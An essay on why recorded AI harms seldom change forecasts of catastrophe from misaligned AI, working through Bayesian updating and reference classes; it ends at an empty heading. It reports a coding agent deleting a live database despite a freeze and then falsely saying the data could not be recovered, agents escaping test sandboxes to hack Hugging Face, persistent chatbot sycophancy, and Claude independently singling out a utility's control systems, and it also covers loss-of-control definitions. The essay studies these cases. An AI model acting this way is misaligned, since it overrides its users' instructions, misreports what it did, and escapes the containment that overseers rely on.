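# Why present-day AI harms rarely change estimates of catastrophe from misaligned AI

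## The harms, the estimates and how evidence changes a probability

Some AI researchers, forecasters and public figures estimate the probability that advanced AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. Writers on the subject often call this probability "p(doom)". Much of the worry concerns misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims other than those its developers or users intended. People might be unable to correct or stop such a system if it were capable enough.

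AI already causes more ordinary harms, and the number of recorded cases has grown fast. The AI Incident Database is an open collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Its editors logged fewer than 100 cases a year until 2022, then 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The OECD compiles a separate count automatically from news reports in many languages, and its monthly total peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026.

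These counts are rough because the database leans towards English-language media and well-publicized events, and its numbers partly depend on what its editors have been working on. Atherton (2026) warned that some of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 came from older reporting, and that systematic collecting produces clusters, such as a batch of cases from Kosovo. More people also use AI each year, so the count could rise even if the rate of harm per use stayed steady or fell. In a business survey that Stanford HAI ran with McKinsey, 8% of organizations reported at least one AI incident in both 2024 and 2025, but among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%.

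Recorded harms from AI have multiplied, but people who publish estimates of catastrophe from misaligned AI seldom cite them. (Whether the estimates have changed is a separate question.) The omission looks odd to an outsider, who might expect a technology's record of small harms to affect forecasts of a catastrophic one, just as insurers raise a driver's premium after a minor collision.

### Misuse, malfunction, misalignment and loss of control

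The usual reply is that the recorded harms are of the wrong kind, so the kinds need care.

Misuse is harm in which a person deliberately uses an AI system for a harmful end. One case is the fraud against Arup, the London-based design and engineering firm. An employee in the finance department of its Hong Kong office received a phishing message, the South China Morning Post reported, and then joined a video call with what appeared to be the firm's chief financial officer and other colleagues. Everyone else on the call was fake. Hong Kong police said the scammers had taken public video and audio of the people they impersonated and used deepfake software to imitate their voices (HKFP, 2024). The fake participants were pre-recorded and never had to answer a question. Fortune (2024) reported that the employee put aside his initial suspicions and sent HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) in 15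 transfers. The software did what the scammers intended, and Arup later confirmed that they had used fake voices and images.

Malfunction is unintended harm from an AI system that fails at its task or oversteps it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs code with little step-by-step direction. Although Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes, the agent deleted the project's live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and about as many companies. It then generated a false message that the deletion could not be undone, but Lemkin recovered the data. He described the events publicly as they happened. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion, called it unacceptable and announced a stricter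 separation between test and live databases.

The death of Adam Raine is harder to classify. He was a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide on 11 April 2025, after months of conversations with OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. In their initial complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), his parents allege that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts, supplied information about methods and drew him away from his family. They also allege that OpenAI launched the model with features designed to foster psychological dependence. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death.

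OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Its lawyers argued in a November 2025 filing, covered in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it. The company also objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the parents had quoted selectively from the chats. A judge has since grouped the suit with others against OpenAI in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), but that order is procedural and does not decide whether ChatGPT caused the death.

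The two sides dispute the kind of harm as well as its cause. OpenAI's lawyers attributed the death in part to the teenager's "misuse" of the product, as Thubron reported in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, and pointed to terms of service that forbid users to seek advice about self-harm. The parents call the product defective, which is closer to malfunction, but they also insist ChatGPT was working exactly as designed. Confidently classifying the case as one kind of harm therefore largely means taking a side in the lawsuit.

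None of these is a clear case of misalignment. The Replit deletion comes closest, because the agent acted against an explicit instruction, but an observer cannot tell from the deletion alone whether the agent was pursuing an unintended aim or had made a mistake.

Whether the Replit deletion was a loss of control depends heavily on the definition. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) collects several. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report* uses a stricter definition, in which systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Such a loss can be active, where the system undermines human control, or passive, where people stop exercising meaningful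 oversight. The case plainly falls short of the stricter definition, because Lemkin noticed the deletion and reversed it, and Replit changed its product.

Other definitions of loss of control would arguably include the deletion of a live database. Barrett and colleagues work in a tradition of safety engineering in which control is lost whenever a system leaves the bounds set for its safe operation, and the deletion fits that description well enough. A bill put before the US Congress in September 2025 also covers it if read literally, because the bill's list of loss-of-control scenarios includes an AI system that behaves contrary to human instruction. People who estimate the chance of catastrophe use the term much more narrowly, to mean that AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them.

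In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, that narrow state is hypothetical, and its authors concede that hard evidence for it does not yet exist, as it does for malicious use. The same authors nonetheless list seven warning signs, among them deception and the unauthorized acquisition of resources, and find that each has already appeared in experiments, academic research or deployed products. They arrange the evidence on a scale from 0 to 5. Isolated incidents in deployment belong at level 2, and level 5 is the point where corrective measures no longer work. On a scale like this a deleted database and a catastrophe could be different rungs of one ladder. On a scheme of separate classes they are simply different things, and much of the disagreement about present harms turns on which picture is right. (The AI agent incidents of 2026 fit neither picture neatly.)

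### What an estimate of catastrophe is an estimate of

A figure such as "10%" needs a stated outcome, cause and date, and often a condition, to be meaningful as a forecast. People who quote such figures regularly leave out one or more of these.

Some authors count only extinction as a catastrophe, while Barrett and colleagues also include the durable disempowerment of humanity, in which people survive but no longer direct their own future. The wider definition covers everything the narrower one does, so a consistent forecaster must give it a probability at least as high. Two people with the same beliefs can therefore publish different estimates if they define catastrophe differently.

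The cause matters more for present harms. An estimate of catastrophe from AI of any kind includes a terrorist using a model to help build a weapon, but an estimate of catastrophe from misaligned AI does not. Evidence that criminals are getting better at using AI could reasonably raise the first estimate without changing the second.

Two forecasters can give the same probability and still disagree if their forecasts cover different periods. Suppose one forecaster in 2026 gives 10% by 2040 and another gives 10% by 2100. If the second spreads the risk evenly over the years, it is roughly 0.14% a year, or only about 2% by 2040, a fifth of the first forecaster's figure. Conditional estimates can also mislead. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of catastrophe *if* someone builds AI far beyond human ability this century, and a 50% chance that someone will, holds an overall estimate of 10% from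 that source. Quoting the 20% beside another person's overall 10% wrongly suggests that the two disagree.

For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 120 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences and 400 registered US voters to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 AI risk scenarios. The scenarios fell into seven classes, including separate ones for misuse, accident and existential risk. Both groups rated the existential scenarios much less likely than economic or ethical harms, and much more damaging. In both groups, likelihood ratings for different misuse scenarios tended to rise and fall together, as did those for different catastrophic scenarios. Voters' ratings for misuse also tended to move with their ratings for political and economic risks, which in turn moved with their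 ratings for catastrophe, whereas the experts mostly rated the classes independently.

We would expect this result if people close to the field judge present harms separately from the risk of catastrophe. But it is weak evidence, because only 120 of the 8,000 experts invited agreed to take part, and a correlation between ratings at one moment doesn't show how any respondent would react to news of another incident.

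### Reference classes

A forecaster can estimate the probability of an event by counting how often similar events have happened. The past events that the forecaster treats as similar are called the reference class. But every event fits into many possible reference classes. A fifty-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs among the fifty-year-olds, the smokers and the marathon runners, and each group has its own death rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

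The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the reference class problem affects more than the definition of probability as frequency. Several rival accounts face a form of it, including versions of the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief. He argued that the versions that escape it constrain belief so little that they no longer explain why probability should guide anyone's decisions. His partial remedy was to treat every probability as conditional. There is a probability of death *given* that someone smokes and another *given* that the person runs, but no unconditional probability underlying them. This removes the puzzle about which number is the true one, but Hájek conceded that a person still has to decide which condition to reason from.

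It is especially hard to choose a reference class for catastrophe from misaligned AI. If it is classed with new technologies, the frequency of human extinction is zero, but if it is classed with species that met a more capable competitor, extinction is fairly common. It could also be classed with predictions that the world is about to end, which have a long record of failure. Incident records are another possible class. The AI Incident Database had assigned more than 1,600 incident numbers by the end of July 2026, and none of them marks an existential catastrophe, but this is no help in estimating the probability because no editor would have been left to record one.

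The incidents raise the same difficulty. The tracker described in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) classifies each case in the database under several schemes, so a single event can belong to several classes. The Replit deletion is one of a great many software failures that have destroyed live data, most of them without AI involvement. It is also one of a smaller and newer group of cases in which an AI agent disregarded a direct order.

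### How an observation changes a probability

Forecasters do not need a single correct reference class to learn from an incident. They need to compare two quantities: how probable the incident was if catastrophe is coming, and how probable it was if catastrophe is not coming. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, then takes a simple form when one writes the probability as odds:

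new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A forecaster who puts the probability of catastrophe from misaligned AI at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, reads about a large deepfake fraud. Criminals with cheap voice-cloning tools will use them whether or not the world is headed for catastrophe, so the fraud might have had a 95% chance of happening if it is and a 90% chance if it isn't. (All the numbers here are illustrative, because nobody has measured these likelihoods.) The ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, which moves the odds from 0.111 to 0.117 and raises the estimate from 10% to about 10.5%.

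If an event has a 30% chance of happening when catastrophe is coming and a 5% chance when it is not, the ratio is 6. Observing the event moves the odds from 1:9 to 6:9, which raises the estimate from 10% to 40%.

Neither the severity of the harm nor surprise by itself enters this calculation. An event with a 1% chance in both worlds may astonish everyone, but the forecaster's estimate stays at exactly 10%.

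The absence of an event is also evidence. If the second event could have happened by a certain date and did not, the forecaster should lower the estimate from 10% to about 7.6%. Under the same assumed numbers, the estimate would have fallen to about 5% if no large deepfake fraud had ever occurred. An expected harm can therefore change the estimate very little when it occurs, even if its absence would have changed it considerably.

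Many weak updates would add up to a strong one if each incident were independent of the others once one knows which world one is in, but the incidents are not independent. After the first few frauds, a forecaster knows that the tools work and that criminals have them, so the next fraud is close to certain in both worlds and its ratio is very nearly 1. If the incidents were independent, twenty with a ratio of 0.95 / 0.90 would together take the forecaster from 10% to about 25%. Applying the same ratio to all 362 incidents logged in 2025 would make catastrophe a near certainty, which is absurd.

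The likelihoods also depend on how the forecaster describes the event, which is the reference class problem again. The Replit deletion was close to inevitable in any world that uses coding agents if the forecaster describes it as software with too much access destroying live data. A forecaster who instead describes it as an AI agent overriding an explicit order and then misreporting the result might find it noticeably less probable in a world where developers can reliably train systems to obey. Two forecasters can therefore both apply Bayes' rule correctly to the deletion, and one will stay at 10% while the other changes their estimate, because they described the event differently.

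## The case that the separation is principled

A forecaster who reads about a deepfake fraud or a deleted database and leaves their estimate alone may have a good reason. The best version of that reason concerns catastrophe from misaligned AI specifically, and it has three premises:

1. In misuse the harmful aim belongs to a person, so the harm is poor evidence about the aims that AI systems acquire.
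2. Fraud and faulty products were likely whether or not catastrophe is coming, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1.
3. Catastrophe requires AI systems that can defeat human attempts to correct them, and the systems in these incidents could not.

The premises about aims and about correction are reasons to think the ratio is close to 1 in a particular case. They do not cover the same incidents, and each has a weakness.

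### Whose aim caused the harm

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways AI might cause human extinction. People could misuse AI, for instance to make biological or chemical weapons, or have accidents with it. Alternatively, an AI system could pursue goals that conflict with human interests.

The weapons route requires a malicious person and a model with enough expert knowledge. The misalignment route usually assumes AI that at least matches humans across a wide range of tasks, and it begins when developers fail to specify what they want. King Midas made this mistake when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat. Almost any goal also gives a system reason to keep running and gather resources, a thesis philosophers call instrumental convergence. A capable system with a badly specified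 goal would therefore tend to resist correction.

The Arup fraud is not evidence about whether developers can give AI systems the right aims. It could have happened even if they had completely solved that problem, because a perfectly obedient tool would have served the scammers just as well.

But the premise does not cover malfunctions. If ChatGPT validated Adam Raine's suicidal thoughts, as his parents allege, it is hard to believe that anyone at OpenAI wanted it to. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this point in Milmo's *Warning over mental health impact of AI chatbots*, where he called the case "the seed of a problem" that would become catastrophic in smarter systems.

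In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in virtually every domain, would kill everyone. In *AI-Induced Psychosis*, a page of the book's online supplement about chatbots that encourage users' delusions, they explicitly reject the inference from small harms now to large harms later, and point out that chatbots have also helped doctors with difficult diagnoses. They do count it as evidence that the behaviour continued while developers were trying to stop it. OpenAI released an update on 25 April 2025 that, by its own account, made its model GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. By 28 April it had changed the model's standing instructions to forbid flattery, and it said it was also refining its training. Users could still easily draw chatbots into delusional conversations in July, and ChatGPT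 was still flattering people in August.

This is a better argument than the one from harm, but the evidence is mixed. OpenAI reported that its next model, GPT-5, cut sycophantic replies from 14.5% to under 6% in tests designed to provoke them. Yudkowsky and Soares cite these figures, but they expect companies to suppress the visible symptom eventually while the underlying mismatch between training and behaviour remains. A researcher named Moore, quoted in Stanford HAI's *AI's Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them*, attributes the problem less to "the evil AI" than to a miscalibrated social sense in models that extend conversations and defer to users. The two explanations are compatible, but a forecaster who already expected AI products to have design faults of this sort will learn little from either.

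### Harms that were coming anyway

Criminals will want money and companies will release faulty products in every future that forecasters take seriously. The Raine family's lawyers, for example, intend to prove that OpenAI rushed its chatbot to market to make billions, according to Arshad (2025) in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*. If they are right, the motive was an ordinary commercial one that would exist even if misalignment turned out to be easy to fix.

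Haste is itself dangerous, because a company that skips tests on a chatbot may skip them on something much more powerful. Evidence of haste therefore pushes the ratio above 1, but only slightly for a forecaster who already knew that AI companies race each other to release products.

An event can also be uninformative because the forecaster has already accounted for its causes. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI software. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* considers the view that the attack followed naturally from two facts observers had already "priced in": AI systems had been finding odd ways to cheat on benchmarks for years, and they had recently reached the level of top human hackers. The writer still insists that the attack was a case of misaligned AI.

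Both can be true, because whether the attack was misalignment is a question of classification, while whether it should change an estimate depends on what the forecaster already believed. The attack adds little for a forecaster who had absorbed the two facts and updated on them earlier, but one who had not thought about either fact, or had never put them together, should update now. Two forecasters can therefore honestly give the same incident different likelihood ratios, one close to 1 and the other not.

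### Systems that people could still correct

Estimates of catastrophe from misaligned AI concern systems that people could not correct. These present-day cases did not involve such systems. The fake executives in the Arup call were recordings. Jason Lemkin got his database back, and Replit changed its product. OpenAI could rewrite ChatGPT's instructions within three days, even though the flattery returned.

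Yudkowsky and Soares hold a strong form of this premise. In *Will there be warning shots?*, another page of their supplement, they deny that damage grows in proportion to ability. They write that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to being hominids did not travel a tenth of the distance to the moon. If they are right that there is a threshold, the damage done below it does not help predict the damage above it, so a low death toll so far is not reassuring.

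The agent incidents of 2026 make this premise harder to defend. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reported that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had used at least one unknown software flaw to escape environments meant to isolate them. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, helped investigate. She wrote that, compared with incidents six months earlier, the Hugging Face attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects that the word "rogue" misleadingly compares agents to people and obscures other issues. People did regain control, so the premise still holds for the past, but its defenders can no longer treat these systems as obviously far from uncorrectable ones.

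### Agreement from opposite directions

People who disagree about almost everything else in the subject accept, for different reasons, that present harms should not change the estimate much.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would give no warning shots, meaning harmful but survivable AI events that make people take the risk of catastrophe more seriously. In their view, a system capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. Any warning shot would therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker AI, and people could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. In their example, a terrorist uses AI to make a devastating bioweapon. AI companies might respond that bad users were the real danger all along, and that they must hurry to build AI for pandemic defence. If the terrorist had first tricked the model into helping, the companies might argue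 that a smarter model would have seen through the trick.

They also doubt that people respond well to shocks in general. Covid-19 killed millions, and nobody could rule out a laboratory leak, yet governments did not ban gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. They allow that a minor AI disaster might lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in government were ready with the proposal, much as officials in Washington who already wanted to topple the government of Iraq used the September 11 attacks to do it.

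Most of this concerns how people respond to an incident, but that response matters to a forecaster too. An incident that led to strict international controls should lower an estimate of catastrophe. A forecaster who expects little response, or a rush to build more AI, doesn't have that reason to lower the estimate.

The response to the Hugging Face attack only partly bears out Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) presented the attack as a warning to the people who defend computer networks. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organizations to develop open tools for securing software and agents, partly out of frustration that Hugging Face had been unable to use leading American models to defend itself. That is close to the response Yudkowsky and Soares feared.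 But Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the risk of extinction, wrote that warning shots like this one had made agreements to slow down more viable. NPR counted OpenAI's chief scientist among those who want the race to slow or stop. Soares himself said in DT Next's *Loss of control* that the attack was possibly a "big moment".

Sceptics start from the other end. They think it is very hard to kill everyone and that many separate things would have to go wrong first. The best-known public versions come from academics and a technology executive rather than from forecasters. Swoboda and colleagues call it the "checkpoints" argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer is simply not to build one. Blake Richards and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and chips, and would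 want to preserve them until the whole economy ran without human labour. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. (By 2023 he did see an existential threat, mainly from malicious use.)

Some arithmetic shows why a sceptic of this sort can ignore most incidents. If five things must all go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, and each has a 40% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 1%. An incident that raises the chance of the first from 40% to 50% raises the total to only about 1.3%.

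The result depends heavily on the probabilities assigned to the later steps. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could earn money in financial markets, persuade or impersonate people, and so acquire what it needed without their help. If so, a system that passes one checkpoint would probably pass the others. If the last four steps each have a 90% chance instead of 40%, the total is 26%, and the same incident raises it to 33%. An incident's effect on a person's estimate therefore depends on whether they think human safeguards would fail separately or together, which they can't learn from a fraud.

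Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) titled their reply to Yudkowsky and Soares *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The view that catastrophe will come without a clear warning is hard to test, but the sceptics' view has a similar problem, because both predict that nothing catastrophic will have happened yet.

### Corporate accountability and the dispute over distraction

Other critics think talk of extinction is the wrong way to discuss AI harms. They treat a biased hiring system or a chatbot linked to a death as a question of what a company did and whether anyone will hold it responsible. They see little point in estimating the chance of extinction, so they don't update an estimate when such harms occur.

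Many of them add that attention to extinction distracts from present harms. A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today, and *Big bang, low bar* takes it as a typical statement of the complaint. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru has called the extinction narrative a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies.

Swoboda and colleagues break the complaint into claims about cause and effect and find little support for most of them. For example, investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than fear of extinction does. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models, the opposite of what one would expect if talk of catastrophe were distracting policymakers from present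 harms. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real, since cleaning biased training data, for instance, might do nothing about extinction. They are not neutral judges, because one of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

The best experimental evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, or to a control group that read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how large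 their impact would be.

Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the smaller increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. One result pointed towards distraction: in the second study, the headlines lowered the rated *impact* of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after correction. The larger third study did not reproduce this drop, finding a negligible rise of 0.11 instead. In every group of the third study, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

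The post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* takes this to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which goes too far. The experiments measured what individuals thought just after reading five headlines. Critics such as Gebru mostly complain about funding, regulation and who gets invited to summits, and a survey experiment can't settle those complaints. The article's regressions also don't test whether reading about present harms changes anyone's view of catastrophe, which would matter more to forecasting.

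### The harm and the capability it reveals

The argument for separation is much stronger for the harm an incident causes than for the skill an AI system shows in causing it. Arup's loss is no evidence about misaligned AI, and the skill was modest because the fake executives never had to answer a question. If they had held a convincing live conversation with the employee, the loss might have been the same, but a forecaster would have learned much more about what the software could do.

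An incident can also reveal a capability without harming anyone. Swoboda and colleagues describe such an incident, in which researchers easily repurposed an AI system for designing medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known.

Misuse cases can also provide evidence of what a system does unprompted. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes intruders who used Anthropic's model Claude to attack a water utility. According to the cybersecurity company Dragos, the intruders had no prior aim of attacking the systems that run the utility's physical equipment. Claude identified those systems independently, rated them a "crown jewel asset" and worked out a way in. The account is second-hand and no physical damage followed, but a forecaster who treated the case only as misuse would overlook what Claude did independently.

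The effect of new information depends on which part of an estimate it concerns. The forecaster in the earlier example gives a 50% chance that someone builds AI far beyond human ability this century and a 20% chance of catastrophe if they do, for a total of 10%. Evidence that AI is more capable than expected might raise the 50% to 60%, and the total to 12%. Evidence that developers can't remove a behaviour they dislike might instead raise the 20% to 30%, and the total to 15%. The amount of money lost in a fraud would change neither the 50% nor the 20%.

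### Many small updates

The most serious objection to the argument is that small updates add up. Twenty independent incidents, each with the opening example's ratio of about 1.06, would raise an estimate from 10% to about 25%. A forecaster who rounds each update to zero ignores a large body of evidence, even though each rounding error is too small to notice.

The reply is that incidents of one kind share a cause and so are not independent. If the first large deepfake fraud shows that cheap voice cloning can fool employees, the forecaster's estimate is about 10.5% after twenty such frauds, the same as after one.

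This reply works for deepfake fraud, but not for incidents with different causes. Good voice cloning can explain a fraud, but not a chatbot that keeps flattering people after its developer tries to stop it, or an agent that breaks out of a test environment. Five independent kinds of incident, each with a likelihood ratio of only 1.3, would together raise an estimate from 10% to 29%.

It also fails when an incident recurs after a serious attempt to prevent it. The first incident shows that the fault exists, but a recurrence is evidence about whether developers can remove such faults, which is much closer to what the forecaster wants to know. Attacks that become more capable faster than forecasters expected also provide new information, even when the type of attack is familiar.

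A long series of well-studied AI failures could also be a reason to lower an estimate of catastrophe. Investigators study every plane crash exhaustively, and Yudkowsky and Soares credit that work with keeping fatal accidents below one per twenty million flight hours. But they deny that AI companies learn from failures in this way, because nobody can trace a chatbot's behaviour to a specific fault the way NASA's engineers traced the fatal Apollo 1 fire to its probable causes in the wiring and a leaky coolant line.

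The reply from shared causes is also easy to abuse. Yudkowsky and Soares describe what they call *The Lemoine Effect*, after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's chatbot was sentient. The most easily alarmed person raises each alarm too early, and others rightly dismiss it but then keep dismissing it out of habit as the technology improves. A forecaster who calls a new incident "more of the same" should be able to name the cause it shares with earlier ones and explain why that cause made this incident likely too.

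## The case that the separation protects existing views

The charge against the separation is that forecasters, perhaps without noticing, describe each incident in whatever way lets them keep their estimates. Every incident has many causes, so a forecaster can nearly always find one that makes it look familiar. They can describe the Replit deletion as one more software failure, which makes it look inevitable, and pick a different sort of description for the next event. If they choose the description after seeing the incident, no incident ever has to change their estimate.

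Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, described this pattern in 1631. If an accused woman had led a bad life, that proved her guilt, but so did a good life, because witches supposedly pretended to be virtuous. Fear and calm in a prisoner were both taken as proof too. Someone who watched a single trial would hear only half of this argument, and might find it reasonable.

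People who expect catastrophe from AI can reason this way as easily as people who don't.

### Three tests of a fair exclusion

Outsiders can examine the rule a forecaster used to exclude an incident, even though they cannot see the forecaster's motives. The exclusion is fair if the forecaster stated the rule before the incident, if the rule treats reassuring and alarming news alike, and if some possible event would count as evidence under it.

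Writers on AI risk distinguished misuse from misalignment years before the Arup fraud, so a forecaster who ignored the fraud on those grounds was applying an old rule. It is harder to show that a forecaster had "priced in" an incident before it happened, because hardly anyone publishes a list of what their estimate already accounts for.

Treating good and bad news alike is harder. Yudkowsky and Soares count the persistence of chatbot flattery as evidence of a deep problem and expect any decline to be superficial. They may be right, but if persistent flattery should raise an estimate of catastrophe, a decline should lower it at least a little. A sceptic who dismisses the Replit deletion as ordinary software trouble makes the opposite mistake by citing Replit's quick repair as proof that people can correct AI systems, since repairing ordinary software trouble wouldn't show that.

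The last test is whether a forecaster can name an event that would change their mind. Yudkowsky and Soares's threshold argument excludes nearly every harm as evidence, but some events would still count. A ban on superintelligence would lower the danger, and a reliable way of tracing a chatbot's behaviour to a specific fault presumably would too. A sceptic who thinks that several safeguards would have to fail separately can name an incident in which they all failed together. A forecaster who can't name any such event isn't basing their estimate on evidence, though it may be justified in some other way.

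These tests detect only rules that a forecaster can bend. A foolish rule can pass all three if the forecaster announces it early and applies it evenly. A forecaster is also sometimes right to redraw the classes after an incident exposes a flaw in them, but should then reclassify the older incidents under the new rule.

### What "we already expected this" commits a forecaster to

The demand for even treatment has an exact form in probability theory. Yudkowsky called it *Conservation of Expected Evidence* in a post of that name. Before looking at a piece of evidence, a person can list the probabilities they might hold afterwards. The average of those, weighted by how likely the person thinks each outcome is, must equal the probability they hold now:

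P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

H is the hypothesis, E is the event, and P(H | E) is the probability of H given that E happens. The rule follows from the laws of probability, because if H is true, E either happens or doesn't.

The forecaster in the deepfake example starts with an estimate of 10% and puts the overall probability of the fraud at 90.5%. Their estimate rises to 10.5% if the fraud happens and falls to about 5.3% if it does not. The weighted average of the two is 10%, as the rule requires.

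"We already expected this" can therefore mean several things, and each commits the speaker to something different. Someone who believes the risk is high might mean that their view predicts harms of this kind better than the alternative does. In that case, they would have had to lower their estimate, by nearly half in this example, if no such fraud had occurred.

The forecaster might instead mean that the fraud was equally likely whether or not their view is right. This likelihood-ratio defence carries no such commitment, but a forecaster who uses it can't also cite the fraud as evidence for their view.

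Sceptics sometimes describe such harms as the growing pains of a useful technology. Suppose a sceptic means this literally and thinks the fraud has a 90% chance of occurring if catastrophe is coming and a 95% chance if it isn't. The fraud should then lower the sceptic's estimate of catastrophe slightly, from 10% to 9.5%, and its absence should raise it to about 18%. But a sceptic would probably not find a year without fraud alarming, which suggests that most sceptics really mean the harm is irrelevant.

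A forecaster who says their estimate already accounted for an incident should be able to say roughly when they changed that estimate and by how much.

It is hard to find anyone who said beforehand what they would conclude if the harms did not come. The lack of such statements is only weak evidence of bad faith, since few people write down what they would think if criminals failed to adopt a useful tool. But it means outsiders can't tell a forecaster who would have lowered their estimate from one who would have kept it.

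The same rule applies to incidents that have not happened yet. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that an AI agent will evade shutdown for a week within five years. They say their estimate of catastrophe would be 30% if this happened and 5% if it didn't. Their estimate today should be 25%. If they say 10%, they are postponing an update they already expect to make.

### Reference class tennis

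AI forecasters have disagreed about the choice of reference class for two decades. The economist Robin Hanson favours the "outside view", in which a forecaster looks up how similar cases turned out and gives little weight to what seems special about the present one. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a mailing-list message to Hanson, Yudkowsky (2005) objected that no past situation was similar enough to the arrival of AI. He added that people who drew analogies tended to choose them after deciding on the answer.

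Yudkowsky later named the problem in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. A commenter called taw had put the "Singularity", roughly the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself beyond human ability, in the class of beliefs that a new world is coming. By taw's count, such beliefs had a 0% success rate. Hanson's class was the rare moments when growth suddenly sped up: the appearance of animal brains about 600 million years ago, then humans, farming and industry. From these he projected that the next jump would make the economy double every week or two. Yudkowsky wrote that if he had to pick a class, he would choose the origin of life and the arrival of human design, after which anyone who had expected things to carry on as before looked absurdly cautious. Another reply in the wider dispute put taw's scepticism in the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, and gave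 that class a 0% success rate too.

Yudkowsky complained that each side could claim afterwards to have picked the right comparison. If AI transformed the world overnight, one side could say it resembled the origin of life. If the economy merely accelerated, another could say AI resembled farming, and if nothing happened, a third could say the predictions resembled a failed prophecy. He preferred to reason about causes and to make only weak, vague predictions.

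The outside view does work in some cases. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, as they said they had with similar work in the past. Yudkowsky's explanation is that a new essay resembles earlier ones about as closely as they resemble each other. Past deepfake frauds are likewise a good guide to the next one, but they are a much worse guide to whether people will lose control of a system far more capable than any that exists.

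Hanson objected in the comments that Yudkowsky had treated him unfairly, since he had engaged with the arguments at length and never claimed that one projection settled the matter. He also thought the two approaches differed only in degree. He argued that anyone reasoning about causes relies on abstractions such as "intelligence" and "self-improving", and should say how well they have worked for other people. This is a fair reply, because a forecaster can choose convenient causes as easily as convenient reference classes.

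The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), advised choosing more than one reference class and comparing their statistics. If they roughly agree, the forecast is probably sound, and if they disagree, the forecaster needs to think more. For catastrophe from AI, the classes disagree about as widely as possible, so a forecaster who mentions only one has skipped the comparison that would have made them less sure.

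### Predicting new facts or absorbing old ones

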